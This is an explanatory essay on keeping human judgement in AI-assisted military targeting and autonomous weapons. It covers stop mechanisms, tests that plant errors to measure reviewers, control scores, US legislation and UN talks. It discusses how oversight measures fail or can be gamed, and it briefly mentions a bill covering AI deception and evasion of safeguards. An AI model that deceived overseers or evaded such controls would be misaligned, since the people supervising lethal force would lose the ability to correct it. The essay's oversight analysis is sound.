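A second reviewer helps if they can catch errors that the first misses. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 out of 100 wrong targets, 15 because the database is wrong and 5 through carelessness. A second reviewer using the same database might catch most of the 5 but none of the 15. Someone with a different source, such as recent images or a contact in the town, could catch some of the 15 as well.

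Letting either person block a strike also increases the number of valid targets rejected by mistake. If each person independently rejects 10% of valid targets, together they reject 19%. A mistaken rejection may only delay a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, but it lets an incoming missile through.

If the officer answers before seeing the recommendation, anyone reading the log can at least tell whether the two reached the same view separately. But the officer may still give way afterwards, as most of Holbrook's participants did when the robot disagreed with them.

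One remedy is to let the officer change an answer only by naming new evidence, and another is to send every disagreement to a third person. Both make it slower to follow correct advice. That delay is acceptable when the officer has hours to decide, but an officer with 90 seconds may have time for a quick first judgement and not for a formal appeal.

### Limits set beforehand

Sometimes nobody can supervise a weapon as it acts. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British government scientists Boardman and McNeish point out that an enemy may jam the link, the weapon may have to respond too fast for a person to supervise it, or there may be more weapons than people to watch them. They say people may then have to exercise control beforehand, through limits on time, area and behaviour and conditions for aborting. The UN expert group's report on its 2021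 session similarly mentions limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use.

Such limits reduce how much someone must understand in the moment, because they reduce the number of harmless things the weapon can encounter. The expected number of wrong attacks is roughly

harmless objects encountered per hour × share mistaken for targets × hours of operation

Suppose a ship's guns may fire only at objects low over the sea that are approaching faster than 300 metres a second, and a harmless object fits that description once in 1,000 hours. Even if the guns fired at every such object, they would make only one mistake in that time. Now suppose drones hunting military vehicles in a city encounter 500 civilian vehicles an hour and mistake one in 1,000 for a target. They would attack a civilian vehicle every two hours. The drones would make 500 times as many mistakes as the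 guns, even though their software is right about 99.9% of civilian vehicles and the ship's software cannot recognise a harmless object at all.

In a city, correctly identifying the target is not enough, because a bus may stop beside it after someone has approved the attack. At sea there are usually fewer bystanders, and most of the debris falls into the water.

Each kind of limit does a different job:

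- A limit on target types excludes objects that a person would need to examine. It fails if the description is too broad, as it was for the Tornado.
- A limit on area keeps the weapon where the commander knows what else is present.
- A limit on duration ends the permission before the commander's information is too old.
- A limit on the number of engagements contains the damage if the other limits were wrong.

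A cap on the number of engagements is much easier to accept for drones than for a ship. A cap of eight would leave a ship defenceless against the last four of 12 missiles. Even the ship's narrow description of a target can fit a friendly aircraft, as when the crew of the *Gettysburg* mistook a returning jet for a cruise missile. Ships that operate with aircraft therefore also need a protected approach lane or a pause in automatic fire while jets are landing.

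The US Department of Defense's directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. The directive exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and select only objects as targets.

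The exemption makes sense for a ship at sea, but its wording also covers a base in a city, where debris could fall on houses. Other reviews and rules still apply there, and the commander would need tighter limits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so anyone relying on these provisions should check for a newer edition.

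### The means to stop

A crew may be able to cancel a shot before launch, abort a missile in flight or order a weapon back to a safe state. The safe state depends on the weapon. A drone can fly home or land in an agreed place, but if a ship's guns stop during an attack, the crew is exposed. A better safe state for the ship might be to let the guns fire only at the narrowest class of missiles.

There may always be a point after which nobody can stop a weapon, according to a summary of the UN group's 2020 discussions that Puscas reproduces. The summary adds that requiring a way to deactivate a weapon might go beyond what states demand of weapons they already use. Designers can still specify when that point comes and display a countdown to it.

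Deciding what a weapon should do after it loses its communication link is harder, because nobody can correct it if it carries on, but an enemy can defeat it with a jammer if it turns back. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive took a middle course for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. After losing contact, they could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but they had to be designed not to select and attack new targets by themselves. A person therefore still chooses the target, but the rule does not protect a bus that arrives later. It would help if the approval expired after a set time, such as five minutes, unless someone renewed it.

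A stop button is useless if the person holding it cannot tell that the weapon is making a mistake. This happens whenever the supervisor's screen shows only the data that misled the software. On the *Gettysburg*, people had the authority to hold fire, but the watch team did not know that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed. A fault light, or a line showing when that equipment last recognised a known friendly aircraft, might have helped.

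Supervisors also need a source of information that the software does not use, such as a camera, a colleague at the airport or the list of returning aircraft. A display can compare information from these sources with the commander's assumptions and sound an alarm when an assumption proves wrong. If the commander assumed that airliners would stay within ten miles of their corridor, the alarm should sound when the first one strays farther, before the software labels any of them hostile.

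### Redesigning a 90-second decision

The crew in the earlier timing example had 90 seconds to judge an aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second. Suppose their old screen shows a red symbol, the word "hostile", a score of 87%, and the speed and height in digits. One officer studies the screen, sends the radio warnings and approves the shot.

The new screen has six lines:

| Line | What the crew sees |
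|---|---|
| Label and reason | Unidentified; "hostile" under the local rule because there is no coded reply and it is outside the corridor |
| Movement | 3,100 metres and climbing, with a drawing of its path so far |
| Evidence against an attack | Climbing, and sending a civil code |
| Equipment | A known friendly aircraft answered the coded signal 40 seconds ago |
| Missing information | No weather data; one airliner in the timetable has no matching track |
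| Time and mode | 90 seconds left; will not fire without approval |

Four people now share the work. For the first 15 seconds, the identification officer's screen leaves out the label and its reason.

- **0 to 15 seconds:** The identification officer studies the measurements and records "attack", "harmless" or "unsure".
- **0 to 60 seconds:** A liaison officer asks civil air traffic control about the aircraft over a line that is already open.
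- **0 to 80 seconds:** A radio operator sends two warnings, which identify the aircraft by its position, course, speed and height.
- **15 to 80 seconds:** The identification officer sees the software's label, compares it with the recorded judgement and picks out the strongest evidence against the view they now hold.
- **80 to 90 seconds:** The commander hears all three reports and decides.

If air traffic control says after 50 seconds that the aircraft is a late departure avoiding a storm, the commander holds fire. If air traffic control knows of no such flight, the pilot stays silent, and the aircraft stops climbing and switches on a fighter's radar, the case for firing is much stronger. If the telephone line is dead, the liaison officer reports "no contact", so that nobody mistakes a broken line for evidence of an attack. The commander should also have decided beforehand what to do if everyone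 is still unsure. Given the casualty figures used above, that means holding fire unless the chance of an attack is over 80%.

The crew can gain time by starting calls before the label appears. The radar and software take 60 seconds to form and label the track. If the screen shows a provisional track after 20 seconds, the people making calls have 130 seconds instead of 90, enough for a third warning. However, they will sometimes ask about a track that turns out to be interference.

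The commander can also use the time after approval to reconsider and cancel. The order takes 30 seconds to reach the launcher, when the aircraft is 15 km away. If the missile averages 750 metres a second, the two close at 1,000 metres a second and meet 15 seconds later. A cancellation sent by the same 30-second route would reach the launcher after the launch. With a separate route that takes three seconds, the crew could prevent the launch until 27 seconds after approval and abort the missile until 42 seconds after it. The radio operator should therefore keep listening after approval, because a late answer from the pilot could still save the aircraft.

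This procedure needs more staff, an open line to civil controllers and a missile that the crew can abort. An attacker could also mislead the crew by copying an airliner's code and path. The procedure does not work for an aircraft flying at 375 metres a second, because the crew would have 30 seconds to judge and no time to give a warning. No airliner in service flies that fast, but a friendly fighter can. Before allowing automatic fire at aircraft flying that fast, the commander would have to give returning fighters a slower approach lane and make sure their pilots knew about it.

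## Testing whether the oversight works

An open telephone line and a screen that shows contrary evidence give a crew the chance to catch a wrong label. To find out whether the crew does catch wrong labels, an inspector has to compare how it responds to right and wrong recommendations. The overall approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show this difference.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

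In an invented example, targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each go through the whole list and reject 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 5 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations among those approved | 55 (5.8%) | 95 (10%) |

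Two reviewers each approved 95% of a list of recommendations, 10% of which were wrong. Reviewer A caught nearly half of the errors. Reviewer B rejected 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the good ones, so 10% of those B approved were still wrong. You would expect the same result from rejecting one file in twenty at random.

Overall accuracy is not a much better measure. A was right about 940 files and B about 860, while someone who approved everything would have been right about 900. A third reviewer, C, who caught 90 of the errors but also rejected 50 good recommendations would be right about 940 files too, yet would let through 10 wrong targets where A let through 55. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can hide such differences when people work with AI.

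An inspector therefore needs both the share of errors caught and the share of good recommendations rejected. The measure d′ from the vigilance research combines them and is about 2.4 for A and zero for B. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same comparison by measuring how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. A accepted 99% of the good recommendations and 55% of the wrong ones, while B accepted 95% of both.

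How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about tests for people who use AI at work, gives a formula for weighing the two. If attacking a wrong target is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a valid one, the reviewer should reject any recommendation with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being wrong. An unopened file on this list has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, so the reviewer should reject by default and approve only after a check has lowered that chance to 1 in 21 or less.

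The reason for a rejection also matters. A reviewer who rejects a file on a school because the picture is blurred may approve it when a sharper picture arrives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with AI models as the overseers, recorded whether an overseer that rejected an error also named the actual fault. The same check would be useful with human reviewers.

Review time is harder to interpret. If a proper check takes at least five minutes and the log shows approvals after 20 seconds, the reviewers did not check properly. But a reviewer may also spend a long time rereading the same outdated database. It is more informative to see whether reviewers spend longer on difficult files and which other sources they open.

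### Planting errors

Nobody in a real headquarters knows which 100 recommendations are wrong. An inspector could ask a second team, with more time and other sources, to re-examine a random sample of approved files. But in 100 files from each reviewer, the team would expect to find about six errors for reviewer A and ten for B, and that gap could easily be due to chance. Planting known errors among the genuine recommendations would reveal the difference much faster, because out of 20 planted errors, A would catch about nine and B about one.

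It takes longer to establish that a reviewer is good. The surgeon Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the calculation to colleagues whose operations had not yet gone badly wrong. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m) multiplied by itself n times. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

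(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

About 60 catches without a miss therefore give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300.

Short demonstrations are very weak evidence that oversight works. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, calculated that five successes in a row give 97% confidence only that reliability is above 50%. The same limit applies to a crew that catches five out of five planted errors in a demonstration.

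A rule that allows no misses also fails many good reviewers. Someone who misses only 1% of errors has a 55% chance of catching 60 in a row. Allowing up to one miss in a test of 93 errors gives the same assurance, and this reviewer would pass it 76% of the time. The inspector has to choose the rule beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until a reviewer catches 60 in a row will eventually pass a mediocre one.

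The calculation assumes that each planted error is an independent test with the same chance of being missed. If 20 reviewers catch three each, the result applies to the team's average, and any one reviewer could be missing up to 63% of errors. A test using 60 outdated database entries also doesn't measure how well reviewers spot wrong coordinates, so each important kind of error needs a separate test with 60 planted errors.

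The test must include good recommendations too, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* advises placing true but surprising items beside the errors. For a targeting staff, such an item might be a real missile launcher parked in a farmyard.

Planting errors in a live weapons system is dangerous, because a reviewer may approve one. In November 1979, test data got into NORAD's live warning system and fighter jets took off. Tests with planted targets therefore need a later safeguard, separate from the software under test, that stops an approved order from reaching a weapon. If the weapon fires within seconds of approval, the test should be run in a simulator.

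### Making the test resemble the work

Airports already test baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows the screener a message that the image was a test. At many airports, European rules require screeners who detect too few of these images to retrain and pass an examination before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

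At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the planted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged that 34% looked physically wrong or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who recognise a fake can score well without being good at finding real weapons. A targeting staff's scores could be inflated in the same way if planted files had unusual reference numbers or always arrived on the day of an inspection.

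Errors must also be about as rare in the test as they are at work, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people looking for rare targets also decide sooner that nothing is there. A test in which half the files are wrong will therefore make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are.

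Planting errors makes errors more common, which changes the behaviour the inspector wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained one. A later experiment suggested that the added displays helped by making the target seem more common. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.

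The participants were students searching for letters, but the result is a good reason to plant errors all year. A score from one week of testing may not hold once the planting stops. If planting is permanent, any extra alertness becomes part of normal work. However, testing this way is slow. A reviewer who spends 14.4 minutes on each file gets through 50 in a 12-hour shift, so planting one error per shift limits planted errors to 2% of the work, but the test then takes 60 shifts to complete.

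The tests must also cover the hours when crews perform worst. Catching sixty errors on weekday mornings is poor evidence that a crew would catch them at three in the morning, after weeks of correct labels. An inspector can spread the errors over the first half-hour of a watch, the end of the watch and the night shifts, and compare the results. In some tests, the software should fail to alert the crew to something they ought to notice. Others should require an officer to reject a recommendation while a commander is waiting for an answer.

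### Freezing the display

A reviewer can catch a planted error through luck or general suspicion. To find out what people understand, Garland and Endsley (1995), in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, include Endsley's own account of a test that freezes a simulation at random moments and blanks the screens. The participants answer questions about the situation, and the researchers compare their answers with what was happening in the simulation. For the crew watching track 0417, the questions might be:

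- **Perceiving:** How high is the aircraft, and is it climbing or descending?
- **Understanding:** Why has the software labelled it hostile, and is any of our equipment out of order?
- **Foreseeing:** Where will it be in a minute, and what will the battery do if nobody touches the controls?

Asking the first question could have shown that the captain of the *Vincennes* believed a climbing airliner was descending. Asking the last could have exposed the mistake of the American officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003.

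Endsley advises against freezing the simulation in the first three to five minutes, or twice within a minute. Each stop should use questions picked at random from a set that covers everything the operator needs to know, because people who can predict the questions pay more attention to those subjects and less to others. Comparing two displays has typically required 30 to 60 answers per question for each display.

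The interruptions could change how people perform. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions, and neither the interruptions nor the expectation of one significantly affected how many aircraft they shot down or lost. However, six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, found more evidence for the validity of this test than for any other measure of situation awareness. People's ratings of their own awareness often did not match it, and may reflect their confidence instead, so asking a crew whether they understood what was happening is a poor substitute for the test. However, much of the favourable evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the test, and there is little evidence on whether it gives consistent results when repeated.

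Blanking the screen before asking questions also tests memory. A supervisor who has forgotten an altitude but knows where to find it may still be able to judge the track. Other methods leave the screen on and time the answers. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, air traffic control instructors faced both kinds of question, rated their own awareness and had to notice errors built into the traffic. A similar combination would suit a weapons crew, since someone can understand a situation and still not dare to press the halt key. It would need adapting. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues from a British defence research centre, found few methods designed for military command and control.

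### Training, practice and staffing

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to train operators, commanders and technical staff in how decision-support systems fail. Teaching them about failures may not be enough, because lessons on automation bias only partly helped the students in Skitka's experiment. Crews also need to practise recognising actual errors, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had rarely done.

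Planted errors can show how often crews need to practise. Suppose a crew catches 95% of them just after training, 93% a month later and 80% after three months. A commander who wants to keep the catch rate above 90% should schedule refresher practice well before the third month. The crew should do some of this practice without the software, so that they can still identify an aircraft when the software fails.

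The same method can determine staffing. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors with 30 minutes per file but only 70% with 15, a headquarters that wants the 95% rate needs 30 minutes for each recommendation. At 1,000 recommendations a day, that is 30,000 minutes of review, or 42 people on 12-hour shifts, not counting time for meals and handovers.

### Near misses and published results

A near miss is an error that did no damage, either because somebody caught it or by luck. One example is the missile from the *Gettysburg* that passed within one or two lengths of a second American jet. Near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but only if people record them and act in time. For example, NORAD's faulty chip had caused a brief false display six days before the alarm of 3 June 1980.

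A useful record includes what the screen showed, which mode the system was in, who noticed the error, what information revealed it and how much time was left. Over a year, these entries might show that most of the errors caught were found through telephone calls to civil controllers, which would be a strong argument for keeping that line staffed. The number of reports is harder to interpret because it can rise when crews become more honest. If a commander punishes everyone who reports a mistake, crews will soon stop reporting them, and the record will look excellent because it leaves the mistakes out.

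*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes compulsory reviews whenever control of a military AI system falls below a set level. Investigators would reconstruct events from the logs, find the cause and decide who was responsible. Technical details could stay classified, but civilian overseers would learn that the incident had happened and what had changed since. Sahoo also suggests international incident reporting modelled on aviation, so that other governments are less likely to mistake a loss of control for deliberate escalation.

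No armed force appears to publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch, or how crews of weapons in service perform on the freeze test. Most public evidence comes from research and accident inquiries. For example, researchers have used the freeze test on infantry platoon leaders in simulated urban combat, and the US Navy published its display trials after the *Vincennes* shooting. Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep results secret, since a list of the errors their crews tend to miss would help an enemy. They could still publish the method and the number of tests, and show the results to legislators with security clearance.

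### Scoring human control

Some researchers want to reduce the quality of human control to a single number. In October 2026, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, proposed a score for cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions. Assessors mark five parts from 0 to 1 and add them up with different weights:

0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

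A weapon scores 0 for override if nobody can abort it, 0.5 if the abort signal depends on a channel that may fail, and 1 if a named operator can always stop it. It scores 0 for time if the damage is irreversible as soon as anyone can see it, and 1 if there are hours to intervene. The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when the target most likely to be civilian has an 85% chance of being so, and 0.98 when the targets are wholly civilian.

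A weighted sum can hide a complete failure in one part. All three of these imaginary weapons pass at 0.875:

| Weakness | Mark for that part | Marks for the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable override | 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| No time to intervene | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| No records afterwards | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The second weapon has a perfect abort control that nobody could use before the damage was done. Nayak and colleagues give the first case in a footnote, and therefore also require each part to reach its own minimum, about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for the others. That solves the problem, but it makes the total unnecessary for deciding which weapons pass, because any weapon that reaches all five minimums will also reach the pass mark. However, their proposed treaty text mentions only the total. Exceeding the pass mark is one of two conditions a state would have to meet to escape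 responsibility for harm.

The marks are also uncertain. The weights are illustrative, and the team designed a panel of human experts to set them but never convened it. The team scored 11 real cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, far below the pass mark, and an imaginary defensive system at 0.91. A language model applied the same marking guide in three separate runs and scored the defensive system between 0.80 and 0.82, which would fail. The score seems better for identifying very poor control than for certifying good control.

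Sahoo uses the lowest of six marks as the score, so high marks cannot make up for a low one. In an invented mission, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing while an enemy feeds them false sensor data. At the 28th minute the marks are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. Their average of 0.78 would call only for closer monitoring, but the lowest is below 0.6, so the drones may take only reversible actions. This rule is safer, but one badly calibrated measure can restrict the whole mission. An enemy could also lower one mark on purpose, as Sahoo acknowledges.

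Neither score tests whether the operator judges well. Nayak and colleagues give full marks for understanding if the state has documented how the weapon behaves, even if the operator has never read the document. One of Sahoo's six marks falls as the gap between the operator's confidence and the machine's grows, so an operator who always matches the machine's confidence gets a perfect mark. To distinguish that operator from a careful one, the score would need to include the share of planted errors the operator catches and the share of good recommendations the operator rejects, with a separate limit for each.

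## Writing human judgement into law and assigning responsibility

Neither the main American rules nor the UN's draft texts require targeting staff to catch a minimum share of planted errors, or give the supervisor of track 0417 a minimum number of seconds to judge. The rules go into detail about the weapon, its tests and the officials who approve it, but contain much less about the person at the screen.

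### The Pentagon's own directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, sets out the standard of appropriate levels of human judgement and the rules on testing and readable interfaces. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive applies to weapons, so this senior review does not cover a decision-support system such as Maven. The law of armed conflict and ordinary targeting rules still bind its users, but the directive does not require anyone to prove to senior officials that a reviewer facing hundreds of recommendations can tell a school from a barracks.

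The directive is also the Pentagon's own order, so the department can rewrite it, and a senior official can waive the review when the military need is urgent. After the June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update, Tan argued that the definitions did not need an overhaul. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating the policy in its part of the annual defence bill. The previous year's defence act had already addressed exceptions, and LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among its notable provisions. A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to change, which is one argument for the bills members of Congress introduced in 2026.

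### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require that people be able to supervise these systems, intervene or terminate an action, and take manual control if something failed. Controllers would get adequate monitoring data, and the military would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

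These records would let an investigator find out why software had picked a building, and let one unit learn from another's near miss. But they concern how the machine chose the target. To judge the reviewer's part, an investigator would also need to know how long the reviewer had the file open and which other sources they consulted.

The committee also wants commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). It is easier to make commanders responsible than to ensure they exercise judgement, because a commander can authorise a night of automatic fire and answer for the results without having understood any of the shots.

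Most of the committee's text follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill sorts weapons into two levels. Level 1 covers those that pose little or no risk to life or safety if they fail to act as designed, and level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. These are levels of danger, and the bill does not specify how much human judgement either one requires.

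The bill has separate levels for AI capabilities that are not weapons. Such a capability reaches level 2 if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the military's ability to carry out the mission. Targeting software would probably qualify because forces depend on it, but the criteria do not include the likely number of civilian deaths. The bill also exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue about whether the bill covers a program like Maven.

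Another exemption covers supervised weapons that engage objects to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. These include Patriot and Aegis, which were involved in some of the best-documented mistaken shootings. The existing directive would still apply to them, and Congress could also limit the exemption to objects moving at missile speeds.

Coons and Reed also allow for a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, provided the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notifies Congress. Any one of the congressional defence committees could object within 30 days. This exception responds to the argument that a person sometimes makes results worse. Its value depends on the quality of the comparison, because an unmonitored weapon can easily look safer than one supervised by a badly trained crew.

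The Senate committee would assign the comparisons, which need good testers, to the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation. The Pentagon proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee's draft is not law. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to take up the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against. A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Anyone setting up a post should take the rules from the signed act, because Congress may change or drop provisions approved in June.

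### Bills on software that recommends targets

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* treats AI used to support lethal targeting, including decision-support software that combines intelligence or recommends targets, as a high-consequence application. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. Before that, the Pentagon would have to test the software, document its known limitations and assumptions, train its users, write procedures for overriding it and set up logs for later investigations.

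The Pentagon would also have to tell Congress who the accountable decision-makers and operators were, normally 15 days before first use. If these rules had applied to Maven, someone would have had to write down the assumption that the building records were current. But the bill would not have limited how many recommendations each reviewer handled.

Three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, proposed the bill that comes closest to applying the lesson of Minab. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. This would force reviewers to look beyond the recommendation. But an old database also counts as a non-AI source, and the error at Minab apparently began with an outdated record. The rule would protect more people if it required a source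 that was recent and independent of the data behind the recommendation.

The same bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because of the "or", having a person who only watches could satisfy this requirement, which also exempts missile defence. Another proposal, described by The Debrief, would name an accountable commander for every engagement involving an AI-enabled weapon and leave that commander with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

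One word can also change which systems a law covers. Gillibrand's definition of autonomous weapons covers those that can select and engage targets by themselves. Another bill before the U.S. Congress covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" them without a human. Under the second wording, a battery that labels a track and then waits for approval could count as autonomous. That would bring more systems under review, but it could leave little attention for the most dangerous ones.

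### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but wanted access for all lawful purposes and would not let a contractor decide what the armed forces could do. After talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

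The Pentagon's objection has merit in a democracy, since voters can replace a government but not a company's executives. Anthropic's concern about reliability also deserves weight, because a developer may know better than the buyer where its model fails. Makers of ordinary weapons also specify the conditions in which their products work.

A supplier's contract, though, is a weak way to protect human judgement at the screen. The supplier may not be able to see what happens on a classified network, and the government can turn to a competitor. A ban on fully autonomous weapons also doesn't cover an officer who spends 20 seconds on each of the software's recommendations before approving it.

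The dispute helped move the question into Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate committee's draft, which would forbid lethal force by autonomous systems without appropriate human judgement. This lets elected representatives debate the limit. Suppliers could still contribute by disclosing faults, and Gillibrand's bill lists undisclosed deceptive behaviour and evasion of safeguards among the incidents it covers.

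### The UN draft and the adopted report

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The members set up a group of governmental experts, which spent 2024 to 2026 working out what an agreement might contain.

The group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A human would assess the legal obligations, and the people responsible for a weapon would be able to anticipate and control its effects. States would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They would also provide training and understandable interfaces, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

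Nearly all of these measures used the word "should". The one on stopping a weapon was looser than it first appears, because states were to make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. A drone that nobody could call back would meet this measure if it switched itself off after an hour, even if it had already hit the wrong vehicle.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft | Gillibrand's bill | UN draft, December 2025 |
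|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Interfaces that trained operators readily understand | Supervision by operators who keep human judgement | Training, with known limitations documented | Understandable interfaces and training |
| Time to judge | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Information | Feedback on the system's status | Adequate monitoring data | No standard for what the screen shows | No standard for what the screen shows |
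| Power to stop | Procedures to deactivate | Termination and manual control | Procedures to override or terminate | Timely deactivation or self-destruction |
| Testing | Realistic tests of the weapon | Realistic tests against adaptive opponents | Realistic tests of the application | Tests and realistic simulations |
| Records | No log of each operator's decision | Data and logic behind target selection | Logs that support investigation | Investigation and reporting of incidents |

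Several of these rules refer to time, but only to how long the weapon may operate or how quickly someone can switch it off. None is based on how long a person needs to check a target, although a headquarters can measure this.

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's description of such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without an operator intervening. The December draft had required the parts to be "functionally integrated".

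Sari thinks the new wording may be much wider. In a network, different sensors may find targets on different days, and each might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it is capable of contributing. States party to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36. They might then also have to review sensors and analytical software that are not weapons in themselves, including some decision-support software. It is unclear whether the group intended this.

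Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of the description. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent. On that reading, a Patriot battery would be covered even when set to semi-automatic, since it can also fire by itself.

The chair also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the machine chooses. A system that chooses within a category still fits the description, but by implication one sent against a chosen formation may not. This distinction matters for Tan's imagined drone swarm, which is sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for any tank in the area, they are choosing from a category,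 regardless of what the commander approved 20 minutes earlier.

The final text omitted some of what earlier drafts contained. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The chair stressed what remained, including a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures based on people being able to understand a weapon's use and effects. The December wording on interfaces or automation bias needs to be checked against the September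 report before it is quoted as agreed.

Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that it creates no new obligations, even where it uses "must", and that "control and human judgment" does not mean constant direct control at every phase of use. Turkey also opposes using the work as a step towards a binding treaty. If other governments read the report this way, it would give operators no right to more time or information.

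### A text whose legal force is undecided

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed that the expert group would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

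The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, which it expects to reduce some of the harm of war. It had told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its own form of control. Under this approach, states can fit control to the weapon, but outsiders have no standard for judging a state's arrangement inadequate.

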